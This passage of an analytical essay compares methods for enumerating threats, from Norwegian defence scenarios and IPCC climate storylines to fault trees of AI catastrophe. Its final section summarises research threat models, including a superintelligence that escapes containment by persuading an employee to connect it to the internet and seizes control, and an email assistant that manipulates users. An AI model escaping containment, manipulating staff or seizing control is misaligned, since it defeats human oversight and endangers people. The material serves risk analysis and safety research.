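A correct class can also be too broad to help planners much. In the 2022 version, "limited attack" covers eight configurations, from a cyber operation to the seizure of an airfield. For a strategic attack, Johansen distinguishes three possibilities for when allied troops join the defence and four areas where they might arrive. That makes 12 variants, even without considering nuclear weapons or whether the allies may operate from Sweden and Finland. To decide what Norway needs, analysts have to write specific scenarios within each class, and they can only write the ones they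 think of. Vatne and colleagues identify limited imagination and creativity as the main source of the risk that a threat will catch Norway unprepared.

### Classes added and dropped

FFI's first revision, in 2014, took place before the operation in Crimea and did not change the grid. It proposed new scenarios within the existing classes, including a terrorist attack three times the size of the one on 22 July 2011. The later revisions changed the classes themselves.

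| Class | 2006 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coercive diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorist attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminality | Yes | – | – |
| Military peacetime operations | Yes | – | – |
| Subversion | – | Yes | – |
| Unconventional warfare | – | – | Yes |
| Military positioning | – | – | Yes |
| Influence operations | – | – | Yes |
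| Economic use of force | – | – | Yes |
| Economic positioning | – | – | Yes |

Some of the new classes repeat earlier material. Military positioning, in which a state uses exercises and patrols to establish a new normal, overlaps heavily with the peacetime operations that FFI had dropped four years earlier. Economic pressure on Norway's government was part of coercive diplomacy in 2006 and now has its own class. Influence operations are new, as are covert attacks by a state's agents or hired fighters, which fall under unconventional warfare.

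FFI had introduced a class called subversion in 2018 to cover events like those in Ukraine. Johansen dropped it because it was defined by what an attacker hoped to achieve, such as paralysing the government, and too little by what the attacker would do. Almost any tool short of open military force could belong to a campaign of subversion, so the class would match almost any event but wouldn't help planners decide what to buy.

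The 2022 grid has two types of actor, three goals, nine methods and six means, giving 324 configurations and 135 pairs. Although it is less than half the size of the first grid, 32 configurations survived instead of 12. One reason is a new goal, "achieve other gain", which covers anything an actor might want except regime change or a change of policy. It appears in 23 of the 32 surviving configurations. This goal makes the goal column complete by definition, as "all other problems" did for the car fault tree, but it is about as uninformative.

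In 2020, FFI allowed only values with direct consequences for the armed forces, which ruled out economic sanctions. Two years later, Johansen also included economic and psychological methods, even though the armed forces have no clear role against them, arguing that nobody can know how relevant a threat is before studying it. But he decided against adding a fifth column to the table for whether an operation is open or covert, because he thought it would add more complexity than information.

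### Threats that the consistency check removed

Johansen attributes the difficulty with Ukraine to methods and means missing from the first grid. The grid certainly lacked cyberattacks and online propaganda, but the published results suggest that the consistency check had also removed something important.

The configurations that survived in the first grid do not include a state using hired fighters or armed rebels to attack another country for political concessions. The grid would describe this case with four values: "state", "political concessions", "attack on infrastructure or population" and "large-scale non-military force", where non-military means that the fighters belong to no recognised military force. These values form six pairs. Five of them appear in surviving configurations, so the group must have rejected the sixth, a state using non-military force. Eight years later, Russian-backed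 fighters were at war in Donbas. In 2022, FFI accepted a similar pair, a state using an "organised civilian force", and it became part of unconventional warfare.

The 2022 check contains exclusions that look doubtful for the same reason:

- **Covert seizure of territory.** Johansen rejected the pair "irregular forces" and "control of part of Norway", reasoning that a covert force has to stay small. His definition of irregular forces includes soldiers who hide their link to a state, and "part of Norway" can be as little as a port or an airfield. In Crimea, soldiers without insignia helped take a whole peninsula. Norway is a harder target, because Russia already had a large naval base in Crimea and many supporters there, so the exclusion may be right. It is still surprising in a revision that Crimea helped to bring about.
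- **Terrorists who want a change of policy.** He also rejected the pair "non-state actor" and "change of policy", because only states have the resources to make such a demand credible. Yet he describes Breivik's goal as stopping immigration from Muslim countries, which is a change of policy. Read strictly, the new grid rules out the attack that he cites as support for the old one. Terrorism remains on the list only because its goal is now "other gain".
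- **Conquest.** Johansen again ruled out the occupation of all Norway, because Russia lacks the forces to achieve it while NATO remains stronger. If he had accepted the pair "state" and "control of the entire territory", exactly one configuration would have joined the 32: a state that occupies the country with large forces to replace its government.

The report is dated 20 January 2022. Five weeks later, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, advanced on Kyiv and failed to take it. The invasion exposes a weakness in Johansen's test, which was whether an attacker could realistically succeed. A government may misjudge its chances, and a failed conquest can do terrible harm. The invasion does not refute his judgement about Norway, because Ukraine had no NATO guarantee.

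Johansen acknowledges that experts can be wrong about what is possible, recalling that planners had written off the Ardennes as unsuitable for mechanised troops before Germany attacked through them in May 1940. His earlier paper recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change doubtful judgements and see which excluded configurations return. It also mentions a variant that rates consistency on a five-point scale rather than as yes or no. Vatne and colleagues warn that strict columns and checks can narrow the problem too early. FFI therefore tests its conclusions against "wildcard" scenarios, which it had considered too far-fetched for the official set.

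These errors are easier to find than the omissions of a workshop. Johansen values the method partly because it leaves a record that outsiders can inspect, and his tables are detailed enough that a reader can find a pair the group rejected 20 years ago. But the record doesn't make the set complete. In the 2018 paper, he writes that the 12 that remain contain "all possible security challenges" to Norway, then concedes at the end that nobody can be certain of this. Vatne and colleagues are more careful. They think an incomplete set is better than none, and that the problem is presenting it as complete.

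### After the invasion of Ukraine

On 9 March 2022, two weeks into the war, Johansen explained in *Hva trenger vi scenarioer til og hvilke scenarioer trenger vi?* (2022) why Norway's next long-term defence plan needed a broader set of scenarios. FFI revised the whole set in 2022 and 2023. According to *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* (FFI, 2024), the war had weakened Russia's conventional forces and tied them down, which made nuclear weapons, limited attacks and hybrid methods more prominent threats. Hybrid methods combine military and non-military tools, often in secret.

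The January 2022 classes already included two of those three threats. The third, nuclear weapons, was less clearly included. FFI had left a nuclear attack out of its set in 2020, and Johansen's January report treated nuclear use as a possible complication of a strategic attack, and one that needed further work.

FFI reports that its analyses with the new scenarios showed few changes on the operational side. The old scenarios may have been varied enough to lead planners to the right capabilities even though they did not predict the war. But FFI produced both sets, so they may also share assumptions. Vatne and colleagues had warned that new team members tend to accept established arguments because the subject is so complex.

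### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

FFI's publications don't compare the grid with a group of experts simply listing threats. Intelligence agencies face a similar choice, and researchers have begun to test it. Many agencies teach structured analytic techniques, set procedures for laying out assumptions, explanations and evidence.

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate these techniques. In a small pilot review, intelligence publications that used them generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than those that did not. This suggests the techniques may help analysts overlook fewer threats, but the analysts who used them were not chosen at random and may have been more thorough anyway.

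In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) doubt that the techniques improve judgement. They argue that a procedure designed to reduce one bias, such as overconfidence, can push analysts into the opposite one, and that agencies do not measure whether this happens. They also question whether dividing a problem into the cells of a table makes judgement more reliable. Each cell requires its own judgement, and the errors may add up. FFI's first check required 176 such judgements, any of which could remove a threat.

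Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses, a popular technique, give some support to these doubts. The analyst draws a table of possible explanations and pieces of evidence, then marks which are consistent with each other. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who had just learned the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who did not use it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported that trained analysts skipped some of the technique's steps, and found only mixed evidence that the technique reduced the tendency to favour one's first explanation.

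The analysts in these trials chose among explanations the researchers gave them. Their task was more like FFI's consistency check than like filling in the columns. The results are therefore a reason to distrust the exclusions in a grid, but they provide little evidence about whether a grid helps people think of more threats.

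## Technology forecasts and climate scenarios

Fritz Zwicky, the Swiss astronomer whose five steps FFI followed, used the method in the 1940s to look for new kinds of jet engine. One of his grids had 11 features, including whether the engine carried all its chemicals or took some from its surroundings, whether it ran continuously or in bursts, and whether it travelled through air, water, earth or a vacuum. Each feature had two, three or four values, which makes 2⁶ × 3² × 4³ = 36,864 combinations. Some were machines that few engineers had considered, such as a jet engine that burrows through the ground. Zwicky became research director of the rocket company Aerojet in 1943 and patented several engines, including some that work under water.

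Writers on forecasting often add that Zwicky's smaller grid from 1943, with 576 engines, contained the engines of Germany's V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket, which were still secret. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because a grid that combines the features of known engines is bound to contain both. Inventors had patented pulse jets, the type of engine in the V-1, decades earlier, and Robert Goddard had launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. To forecast the German weapons, Zwicky would have had to pick these two engines out of the 576. The story comes mostly from accounts written some 20 years later, which give little sign that he did.

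A grid like Zwicky's leaves its user with thousands of options in no order of importance. In the 1960s Honeywell, an American maker of control systems and aerospace equipment, tried to rank military and space technologies with a large relevance tree. It called the project PATTERN, for Planning Assistance Through Technical Evaluation of Relevance Numbers. Experts from several company divisions first wrote a two-volume scenario as background for their judgements. Their tree ran from the national objectives of military and scientific pre-eminence down to the shortcomings of existing technology.

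At each node, the experts chose criteria, weighted them, and rated every alternative against each one. Suppose the node is "find enemy submarines" and the criteria are effectiveness (weight 0.6) and speed of deployment (0.4). Patrol aircraft get 0.5 of the points for effectiveness and 0.2 of the points for speed, so their relevance number is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Other systems share the remaining 0.62. If finding submarines has a relevance of 0.10 to the national objective, patrol aircraft have a relevance to it of 0.10 × 0.38 = 0.038.

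Like the people who judged the car fault tree, the experts divided a fixed total among the listed branches, so the results did not show whether a system was missing from the list. The tree also required thousands of separate judgements from senior technical staff. Nobody appears to have published a check of whether the shortcomings ranked highest turned out to matter most.

*A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* adapted the technique to study an opponent. Its tree begins with Soviet national goals and ends with specific tasks the Soviet Union might carry out to reach them. The structure resembles an attack tree, though the analysts also wanted to rank the tasks.

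### Four storylines for the climate

Climate research provides a better test, because researchers could compare the futures experts wrote with those that followed from the experts' own assumptions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). Six modelling teams produced them after a literature review and an open call for comments.

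The writers began with two questions: whether the world would become more global or more regional, and whether people would put economic growth or social and environmental aims first. The answers define four families of scenarios, each with its own storyline. Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006), in *The consistency of the IPCC SRES scenarios consistent with recent literature*, summarise the main assumptions:

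| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Global, free markets | Self-reliant regions | Global, social and environmental aims | Local solutions to environmental problems |
| Population | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Economic growth | Very high | Low in developing countries, medium in industrialised ones | High | Medium |
| Energy use | Very high | High | Low | Medium |
| Technological progress | Rapid | Slow | Rapid | Medium |

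A1 also comes in three versions, which rely mainly on fossil fuels, mainly on other energy sources, or on a balance of the two.

The four families cover every combination of answers to the two opening questions, but each storyline also includes many other assumptions. For example, no family combines a high population with rapid technological progress. Van Vuuren and O'Neill point out that the four families are neither a complete list of possible outcomes nor a representative sample of them. More families have high energy use than low, and more have a low population than a high one.

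### Scoring how assumptions fit together

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart and his colleagues had been developing a way to check such combinations since 2001. In **cross-impact balance analysis**, experts judge how strongly each assumption about the future supports or opposes every other, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A computer then adds up the scores for every combination.

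This invented example has three factors, each with two possible values: income (high or low), climate policy (strong or weak) and energy (coal or clean). Each number shows how strongly the value in the row supports the value at the top of the column.

| | High income | Strong climate policy | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | | +1 | +1 |
| Low income | | −3 | +1 |
| Strong climate policy | 0 | | −3 |
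| Weak climate policy | 0 | | +2 |
| Coal | +1 | −2 | |
| Clean energy | 0 | +2 | |

To keep the table small, the opposite value gets the same number with the sign reversed. A large coal industry will resist a strong climate policy, so coal counts −2 towards a strong policy and +2 towards a weak one.

Take a rich world with a weak climate policy that burns coal. The analyst checks each factor against the other two:

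- **Income:** weak policy gives 0 and coal gives +1, a total of +1 for high income.
- **Policy:** high income gives +1 and coal gives −2, a total of −1 for a strong policy and +1 for a weak one.
- **Energy:** high income gives +1 and weak policy gives +2, a total of +3 for coal.

Each value in the combination scores higher than its alternatives, so the combination is consistent. If clean energy replaces coal and the rest stays the same, high income and weak policy still give coal +3 and clean energy −3, so clean energy scores 6 points below coal. The inconsistency score is the largest such gap in a combination, which is 6 here.

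| Income | Climate policy | Energy | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Clean | 0 |
| High | Weak | Coal | 0 |
| Low | Strong | Clean | 2 |
| Low | Weak | Coal | 2 |
| High | Strong | Coal | 4 |
| High | Weak | Clean | 6 |
| Low | Weak | Clean | 6 |
| Low | Strong | Coal | 10 |

Experts who associate wealth with environmental care might write one storyline about a rich, clean world and another about a poor one that burns coal. They could easily overlook a rich world that burns coal, even though it fits their own scores better than the poor one. FFI's yes-or-no check could also have removed this rich, coal-burning world, because anyone who believed that rich countries adopt strong climate policies might have rejected the pair "high income" and "weak policy". Here, that belief counts for one point, and the influence of coal outweighs it.

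The number of judgements needed limits the size of the matrix. In *Konsistente Rahmendaten für Modellierungen und Szenariobildung im Umweltbundesamt*, a study for Germany's environment agency, Weimer-Jehle, Wassermann and Kosow (2011) recommend about 9 to 15 factors, because people can often manage without the method when there are only a few, and the work grows steeply when there are many more. Their own matrix had ten factors and produced 22 fully consistent scenarios. They examined "wild cards" such as an economic crisis separately.

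### What the storylines left out

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied the method to the IPCC's work. They scored the factors using the relationships the IPCC's experts had assumed, generated a very large number of combinations, and ranked them by consistency. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. Many fully consistent combinations were missing from the IPCC's set, which particularly under-represented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

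Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes the doctoral research behind the paper in more detail. Some futures whose emissions might exceed any in the IPCC's report were perfectly consistent, and they remained highly robust when she changed individual judgements. The rank of the lowest-emission version of A1 depended heavily on a judgement about politics, because this version became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on the energy system.

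This is better evidence for enumeration than a comparison between two teams would be, because Schweizer and Kriegler found the missing futures by following the experts' own assumptions. A team that disagreed with the IPCC about coal would have written different storylines for that reason alone. As in Gettys's parking experiments, people had more useful knowledge than they put on their list.

But the comparison is weak evidence about recall, because the computer's ranking served as the reference list, much as the threat catalogue did in the STRIDE study. The IPCC's experts also wanted a small set of stories spanning a wide range, and any four stories would leave out most of the consistent combinations. The serious criticism is that a whole type of high-emissions future got too little attention.

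Within A1, the experts had written one group of scenarios in which the world replaces conventional oil and gas with synthetic fuels made from coal, and another in which it turns to unconventional oil and gas. According to a footnote in the report, the IPCC decided to merge the two into one "fossil intensive" group, illustrated by a single scenario, when governments met in Kathmandu in March 2000 to approve the summary for policymakers. That scenario came from the oil and gas group.

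The meeting also made fossil fuels more prominent in one respect. The draft had recommended at least four scenarios, one from each family, and the delegates added the fossil-intensive one and a version with mainly non-fossil energy. The coal-based future may not be exactly the type that Schweizer and Kriegler thought was under-represented, but experts had found and described it, and later readers could miss it because a committee had shortened the list.

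### Thirteen factors and 1.6 million combinations

Schweizer then worked with Brian O'Neill, who had co-written the 2006 check of the storylines, on the scenarios that would replace them, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. This time the enumeration came early enough to influence the scenarios.

Schweizer and O'Neill first asked 74 experts which social and economic factors would most affect how hard it is to cut emissions and to adapt to a changing climate. The 25 who replied in time mentioned income most often, followed by extreme poverty and population. The researchers kept every factor that at least a quarter of respondents chose. They also kept education, which 24% chose, because participants at an earlier workshop had discussed it at length. Each of the resulting 13 factors could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gave 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations.

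The matrix needed 13 × 12 × 3 × 3 = 1,404 scores, because each of the 13 factors could affect the 12 others, and each of a factor's three trends could affect each of another factor's three trends. Nineteen experts divided the work by field. Those who attended a workshop each supplied 108 scores in an hour or less. At that rate, one person could fill in the matrix in 13 hours or less, whereas reading every combination of trends at one a minute would take more than 13 years of full-time work.

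The worst combinations had inconsistency scores of 93 or more. Schweizer and O'Neill kept the 1,000 with the lowest scores, about one in 1,600, which ranged from 0 to 9. They wrote that they might have done better to examine more combinations, and did not claim that those scoring above 9 were impossible.

The planners of the new pathways had already chosen five types of world. In three of them, the challenges of cutting emissions and of adapting are both low, both medium or both high. In the other two, one challenge is much greater than the other. The 1,000 combinations included examples of all five types, though the two challenges were similar in 850 of them. One surprise was a world with rapid innovation and falling carbon intensity, but poor government. It has the technology to cut emissions, yet many of its people remain poor and badly educated. Someone writing a single narrative about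 technological progress could easily have assumed that both problems were solved.

The surprising result was less secure than it looked. The researchers had enough scores to split them into two panels and repeat the analysis. Both panels showed a link between poor government and greater difficulty in adapting, but they differed on the role of innovation.

Experts supplied the factors and the scores, and the computer combined them. This helps because nobody can keep 13 interacting factors in mind at once, but the computer cannot add a factor that the experts left out. None of the 13 factors was war or a pandemic, and all of them were global averages, which can hide a famine or a collapsing state in one region. Schweizer and O'Neill thought that a less structured survey might have produced a better list of factors, so they wanted more open-ended suggestions at the start of their systematic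 procedure.

Choosing only the most consistent combinations creates another problem. The best 1,000 may contain many near-copies of the same future, so a planner with room for five scenarios could end up with five versions of the same prosperous, clean world. In *Telling better stories*, a reply to Schweizer and Kriegler, Kemp-Benedict (2012) thought their method would be useful for the next climate scenarios, and more useful if combined with techniques that ensure diversity.

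### Coal after 2000

Whether the neglected futures mattered depends on the period examined. Van Vuuren and O'Neill compared the IPCC's scenarios with data for 1990 to 2000 and with newer projections. They found the scenarios largely consistent with both and saw no immediate need for a large update. Their data ended just before coal use began to climb rapidly, especially in China.

Sheehan (2008), in *The new global growth path*, expected global coal use to rise by nearly 60% in the decade to 2010. He also warned that carbon dioxide emissions from fuel would nearly double between 2000 and 2020 if governments kept their 2006 policies. He criticised the IPCC's main scenarios for failing to reflect this new path.

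Schweizer wrote that her analysis had anticipated the rise in emissions, which had been tracking the highest rates that the IPCC considered. Her analysis deserves only limited credit as a forecast. The studies she cites for the rise date from 2006 to 2008, so the evidence was already available when her fellowship began. Emissions were also still within the IPCC's range. Its full set of scenarios had allowed for rapid growth, even if readers who used only the four main ones might not have taken it seriously enough. A few years of data also cannot confirm a storyline that runs to 2100.

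Coal use rose by about half between 2000 and 2010, but by only about a tenth between 2010 and 2024. In 2019, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were roughly 45% above their 2000 level, well short of the near-doubling by 2020 that Sheehan had projected under unchanged policies. It would have helped planners in 2000 to think harder about a coal boom, though by 2010 they would have been wrong to assume that the boom would last all century.

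In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) call futures with a vast expansion of coal use "exceptionally unlikely". They argue that energy models have been biased towards coal because of their assumptions about how much of it people could cheaply extract. If they are right, a method that ranks such futures as perfectly consistent could lead analysts to focus on the wrong scenarios.

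The two findings are compatible, however. In the small matrix above, the rich world that burns coal and the rich world with clean energy both score 0, but they need not be equally likely. Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90%. That makes the clean world more likely, but it doesn't make the coal world inconsistent. A consistency score measures whether the parts of a future support each other, not how likely that future is. This is a reason for someone looking for threats to keep a consistent future on the list until there is evidence about its likelihood, and to revise that judgement when the evidence changes.

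The reverse mistake, discarding every inconsistent combination, may be more dangerous, because it may remove crises as well as implausible futures. The scores identify arrangements that reinforce themselves, but an inconsistent combination can still occur for a while. Schweizer described the less consistent IPCC storylines as unstable or transitional. A country might well have both a strong climate policy and a large coal industry for ten years while the conflict between them is resolved. Some researchers object to using consistency as a test because change often begins with contradictions.

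Modellers now also check scenarios against past data. The IAM Consortium, an association of teams that build models of the economy and climate, flags scenarios whose coal production figures don't match historical values. This helps remove scenarios with inaccurate starting points, but it can't identify possible futures that modellers have left out.

### Looking for reasons instead of combinations

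Schweizer's doctoral research included a second way to widen a forecast, which did not need a matrix. To set upper and lower limits for American electricity demand in 2050, she looked for reasons why demand might be extremely high or low. She considered both extremes because past long-term forecasts of American energy demand had been nearly 75% too high on average.

For the high case, she imagined that severe climate change had led people to switch from fossil fuels to electricity while efficiency improved no faster than before. Plug-in hybrid cars added about 40% to a simple projection of past trends, air conditioning about 10%, and heat pumps about 8%. For the low case, she assumed a mild climate and found that greater efficiency could cut expected demand by 40%.

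Her range was much wider than the one in the US Energy Information Administration's outlooks for 2008 and 2009, which allowed for little technological change. The comparison is somewhat favorable to her method, because those outlooks stopped at 2030 and uncertainty grows with time. A wide range is also easy to produce, and only later events can show whether the extra width was useful. But she asked what would have to happen for the official forecasters to be badly wrong, and this led her to possibilities they had left out. Any group of experts can ask the same question in an afternoon.

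## Trees of AI catastrophe

Researchers have also drawn trees of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. They had no accident reports to work from, so they based the branches on other people's arguments or on logic.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They considered only one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware, and each version builds a better one. This process, called a takeoff, ends in a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe.

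That catastrophe is the top event. It happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

| Main branch | Conditions, all necessary |
|---|---|
| The ASI gains a decisive advantage over humanity | 1. Superintelligence through takeoff is possible |
| | 2. People create a seed AI |
| | 3. Containment fails |
| The ASI acts unsafely | 4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| | 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe |
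| | 6. Nothing deters it |

The idea of a decisive advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination".

Barrett and Baum divided three of the conditions further. A seed AI could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. New designs include a general AI about as capable as a person, a specialized AI good at little besides AI research, and a partial copy of the brain. Emulation is an AND gate because people must scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model, and run the model.

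Containment has two layers. The first is limiting the takeoff, which may be fast or slow and may come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. The second is containing the finished superintelligence. This containment fails if nobody tries it or if the AI escapes.

Barrett and Baum found two main approaches in the literature to making an AI's goals safe. Developers could prove mathematically before launch that the goals will be safe, or they could train the AI as it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child. The tree adds a third entry for any other approach. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a fault, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during the takeoff. The tree lists every combination, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

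A complete route from the bottom of the tree to the top might go like this:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement turns out to be possible.
2. A company builds a program that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at AI research. It can improve itself, so a seed AI now exists.
3. Over several months the program writes better versions of itself, and the company fails to limit them. The resulting superintelligence persuades an employee to connect it to the internet and gains a decisive advantage.
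4. The company never tried to prove that the AI's goals were safe. It relied on training during the takeoff, but it had the wrong theory about what to reward.
5. The AI keeps its unsafe goals as it becomes more intelligent.
6. Nobody can make a threat that would change its plans, and it causes the catastrophe.

### What a tree adds to what experts have written

Barrett and Baum derived the tree's structure from published literature and drew heavily on Bostrom for the types of seed AI, so most of the content was already in print. Such a tree could still reveal combinations that no single author had considered. Theirs contains seven types of seed AI, six types of takeoff and two ways for the final containment to fail, which gives 7 × 6 × 2 = 84 routes to a decisive advantage. But Barrett and Baum describe the parts without going through the combinations, where the tree was most likely to produce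 something new.

That count assumes that both layers of containment must fail. The paper is unclear on this point because one sentence joins the two layers with "or" and the next joins them with "and". Only "and" makes sense, because a superintelligence that stays confined has not gained control of anything. A reader might miss the slip in ordinary prose, but anyone drawing the tree has to choose between an AND gate and an OR gate.

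Two other gates are labelled "AND/OR?" because Barrett and Baum did not know which was right. One concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else. Any one of these may be enough, in which case safety fails only if all four fail, or the AI may need all four, in which case safety fails if any one does. Suppose each measure works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of failure is then 0.2⁴ = 0.16% in the first case and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% in the second. This is the most useful result in the paper because it identifies a question that the experts had not settled and that greatly affects the chance of failure.

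Barrett and Baum also marked the points on the tree at which five interventions would act, including review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI itself. They suggest that a review board might have more influence over a large project to copy part of the brain than over an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. The interventions came largely from a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy.

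### Putting numbers on the tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the tree to compare Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, a more optimistic AI researcher. They assigned conditions 1, 2 and 6 a probability of 1 for convenience and estimated the others from the two men's writings. They then combined the two sets of estimates, giving more weight to whichever argument they found more plausible.

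| | Bostrom's views | Goertzel's views | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe (the product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Baum and colleagues offer these figures mainly as an illustration, and they learned more from the tree's structure than from the numbers. Strong confinement makes an AI easier to contain, but it also cuts the AI off from people, from whom it might learn human values. If confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 0.6 to 0.3, but raises the chance that humans fail to make the goals safe from 0.4 to 0.9, the product of the two rises from 0.24 to 0.27, making catastrophe slightly more likely. The tree combines in one calculation Bostrom's earlier argument for isolating such a project and Goertzel's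 for keeping it open.

Multiplying the conditions' probabilities carries the same danger as it did in the *Reactor Safety Study*, because the conditions may affect one another. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. At least two of the six conditions here are linked, because training an AI during takeoff requires a slow takeoff. A fast one would defeat both the limits on the AI's growth and one of the two main ways of making its goals safe.

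The essay *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes disasters that require several conditions at once from disasters that any one of several conditions can cause. Leaving a necessary condition out of a tree makes the calculated risk too high, and leaving out an alternative route makes it too low. Setting a necessary condition's probability to 1 also makes the risk too high, and Baum and colleagues say that their 0.25 is probably an overestimate for this reason. They also warn that two experts may not represent the full range of plausible views, and that adding others could move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

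### Catastrophes with no place on the tree

The tree has six catch-all entries, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", but all of them fall within one scenario, in which a self-improving AI takes over. The tree has no top-level catch-all for other kinds of AI catastrophe.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), written in the same month as Barrett and Baum's final draft, Sotala described four routes to a decisive advantage. In one, AI gradually makes up more of the economy and people hand over more control to it. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he argued that a catastrophe need not involve world domination, because an AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people and still fail to take over. He therefore introduced a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic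 risk to society. The book chapter he was summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, also considers dangerous abilities in AI well short of superintelligence.

Sotala had commented on a draft of Barrett and Baum's paper, so the tree may have influenced him. But the condition he relaxed came from Bostrom's book, and anyone who had read the book could have questioned it.

The definition of the top event also excluded humanity losing control of its future, because Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that this is not catastrophic in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a permanent loss of human influence as one of three possible endpoints, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They give it a separate chain of events that requires no sudden disaster, in which people transfer authority to AI, their influence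 erodes, and they lose any realistic way to restore it. They add that blocking one step reduces the risk from that pathway, but that nobody can say much about the overall risk without examining the other pathways.

A catch-all category can hide an important possibility even when the tree covers it. The tree names only one route to general AI, a network of AIs that becomes intelligent as a whole, and puts all others under "other AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Leading developers have since pursued general AI mainly by training large language models, which fit under "other AGI", or under the research specialist if programming is their main strength. Yet someone who read the tree in 2016 would not have learned to watch for language models.

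### Five questions about the creators

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, used logic to build a tree meant to have a place for every society-scale harm that AI could cause. An analyst takes a harm and asks up to five questions about the AI's creators, stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
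| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are they primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell wrote short stories for the first four types. In the Type 2 story, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks. In the Type 3 story, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when they feel nervous, and gradually teaches people to distrust each other. The Type 1 story, the longest, describes a "production web" in which companies automate their management and then almost everything else to keep up with competitors. The automated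 companies trade with each other until they no longer need people, and eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans depend on. No company planned this, and stopping any single one would not help much.

The paper compares these questions to a fault tree, which it describes as a way for safety engineers to ensure that they have covered all possible failures. Vesely and colleagues don't claim this in their handbook. Critch and Russell's questions also differ from a fault tree because they only sort harms by who was responsible and what they intended, without showing how causes combine.

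If each question has a yes-or-no answer for every harm, the tree sorts every harm into exactly one type, so it is exhaustive. Critch and Russell accept that being exhaustive is not enough to make a taxonomy useful. They point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, but would teach analysts nothing.

### Covering a threat without finding it

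The purchasing agent from the invoice example faced 20 real threats. Suppose a team writes down two headings, "somebody intended the loss" and "nobody intended the loss". The headings cover all 20 threats, but the team has not named any of them. The agent's habit of paying doubtful invoices when a deadline is close belongs under the second heading whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Adding "other" has the same effect on a longer list. It makes a list of hidden instructions, fake suppliers and bribed staff exhaustive, but the team learns nothing new. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* classifies the cause of a risk as AI, human or "other". The third value is sensible in a database, where every entry needs a place, but it doesn't describe a risk.

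Each "no" branch in Critch and Russell's tree works partly like an "other" category. Type 1 contains every harm for which no unified group is accountable, including harms that nobody has imagined. Critch and Russell call it a hedge in case the remaining types are not exhaustive.

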